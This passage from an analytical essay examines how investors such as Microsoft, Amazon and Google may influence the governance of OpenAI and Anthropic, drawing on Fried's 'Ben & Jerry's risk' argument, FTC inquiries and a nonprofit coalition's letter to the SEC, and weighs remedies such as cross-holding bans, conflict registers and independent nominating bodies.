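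Disagreements between managers and investors are the most useful evidence, because when both want the same thing, nobody can tell who prevailed. OpenAI wanted to buy computing power from other companies, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and then its right to match competing offers. In return, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and gave Microsoft a licence until 2032. That looks like a bargain between two strong parties. OpenAI's managers had also planned a change to the nonprofit's control that would have suited investors too, but two state officials stopped them.

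### The case for investors' influence

Some of the influence critics complain about may be good for the labs. Investors check a company's contracts and accounts before they invest, and they can bring experience that a young company's directors lack. Most of the people Nadella suggested for OpenAI's board in 2023 had run large organisations, which the old board had not shown it could do.

Fried goes further and argues that people who guard a company's mission need to fear its investors. In a paper, he and Idan Reiter describe the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several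 American states sold their pension funds' Unilever shares. The next year Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell it.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors who thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe lab have gone and he is still there. When Fried commented, before Anthropic published its prospectus, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could abolish the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried thought this power made the arrangement workable, because the guardians "don't want to be thrown out" and would give way before investors had to act.

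Both of Fried's examples also support the critics. Unilever defeated directors whose independence it had promised to respect, and Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped defeat a board over which Microsoft had no formal power. Fried attributes the failures to guardians who could do as they liked, but in each case the guardians were weaker than a company with money at stake. He regards the threat of removal as healthy discipline, while the critics see the same threat as investors' power over the mission. Whether it is healthy depends on how often the guardians are mistaken, and three companies are too few to establish that.

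Investors also argue, more narrowly, that keeping a rival's allies off the board protects the lab too. This is true of a director who might leak product plans, but not of one who might find the lab a cheaper supplier. Diane Greene had few current secrets to pass on in either direction, but she knew the cloud business well enough to judge Microsoft's prices. The argument is therefore stronger against current executives of rival companies than against the candidates Microsoft is known to have opposed.

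An investor's scrutiny also may not extend to the mission. Scott noticed in 2018 that OpenAI's plans might not be what its donors had paid for. Microsoft invested the next year, and it had no duty to those donors that would have required it not to.

### Khan's warning and the coalition's letter

FTC chair Khan opened the agency's inquiry into the AI partnerships in January 2024. The next month, Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024) reported that she was looking for evidence that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their investments. The resulting study found links between investment and cloud spending, as well as some exclusivity terms.

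In November 2026, as Anthropic listed its shares, Khan told Axios that Amazon's and Google's stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that such conflicts exist. But a conflict between two companies' businesses does not show that either has influenced the other's governance, and Amazon and Google have neither votes nor seats on Anthropic's board. Andrew Ferguson, Khan's successor, had objected in 2025 that the FTC had studied too few partnerships to support predictions about the industry.

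Other critics are more concerned about the wider economy. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) presents the labs' ties to the technology giants as a danger to workers and retirement savings, including the savings of people who own no AI shares. The critics in McQue's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expect the listing to test Anthropic's commitment to safety. That pressure would come from shareholders in general, and would remain even if Amazon and Google sold their stakes.

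EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, as OpenAI prepared to list. The coalition asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose all its governance risks and what they could cost investors, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), a short report on a Chinese financial news site. The report adds that OpenAI would be the first listed company controlled by a charity, and that the charity must put its mission ahead of the share price. It also warns that a court might order OpenAI to transfer more shares to the charity, because nobody independently valued the charity's assets in the restructuring.

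The letter offers mixed support for the argument that investors have shaped OpenAI to their own advantage. If the Foundation's control is a serious risk to shareholders, the mission must still have some influence over the company. But the letter's concern about the valuation supports the argument, since it implies that investors may have received part of what belonged to the charity. OpenAI's lawyers answered a similar accusation at the trial by pointing out that the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion, making it one of the richest charities in the world. Without an independent valuation, however, the size of the stake does not establish that it was fair.

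Better disclosure could also put the Foundation under pressure. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement because its structure kept it from listing at a good price. Their answer would be a much better test of whether governance favours investors than anything that has happened so far.

### Cross-holding bans, registers and nominating bodies

The most drastic remedy would ban companies with their own AI models from owning shares in competing labs. This would end the accounting gains that give Amazon an interest in Anthropic's share price, along with any consultation rights attached to the investment. But it would also remove a major source of funding. Before the listing, Amazon and Google had put about $41 billion into Anthropic, more than a quarter of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says it had raised. Forcing them to sell their current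 stakes would put about $308 billion of shares on the market at the offer price, more than three times what Anthropic's public offering raised.

A ban could also move the investors' interests further from the lab's, because a supplier without shares has no reason to welcome the lab's switch to a better competitor, even when the lab would benefit. The supply contracts, which give Amazon and Google much of their influence, would continue. A narrower rule against owning shares in two rival labs would have fewer drawbacks and would address the risk that Microsoft passes information between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would not change Amazon's or Google's position.

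A public register of conflicts would be far less burdensome. Each lab could list its directors' outside posts, large shareholdings and close ties to competitors, along with any investor's objection to a board candidate. Microsoft opposed Greene in November 2023, but the public learned this in May 2026, and only because Musk had sued. With a register, people could have asked OpenAI about the objection while it was still forming its new board.

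The main drawback of a register would be the loss of directors' privacy. Shivon Zilis had agreed to keep the identity of her first two children's father confidential, so she would have had to break that agreement or give up her seat. Some good candidates would refuse to serve. Investors might also stop putting their objections in writing, and phone calls that neither side reported would not appear in the register. It would work better for shareholdings and jobs, which outsiders can check, than for informal advice.

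Independent nominating bodies would choose directors without asking investors or managers for approval. Anthropic's Trust already chooses a majority of the company's board this way. Fried warns that the need to win over the Trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving company. He and Reiter note that when Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI and founded their own companies, neither set up guardians of this kind.

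Nominators who are independent of investors may still know little about the lab's work. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. A founder or investor who influences the choice of nominators can also still influence the board indirectly. Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees, who now choose their own successors, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors do. Even directors chosen without Amazon's involvement would have to plan around a contract that commits Anthropic to pay Amazon at least $110 billion.
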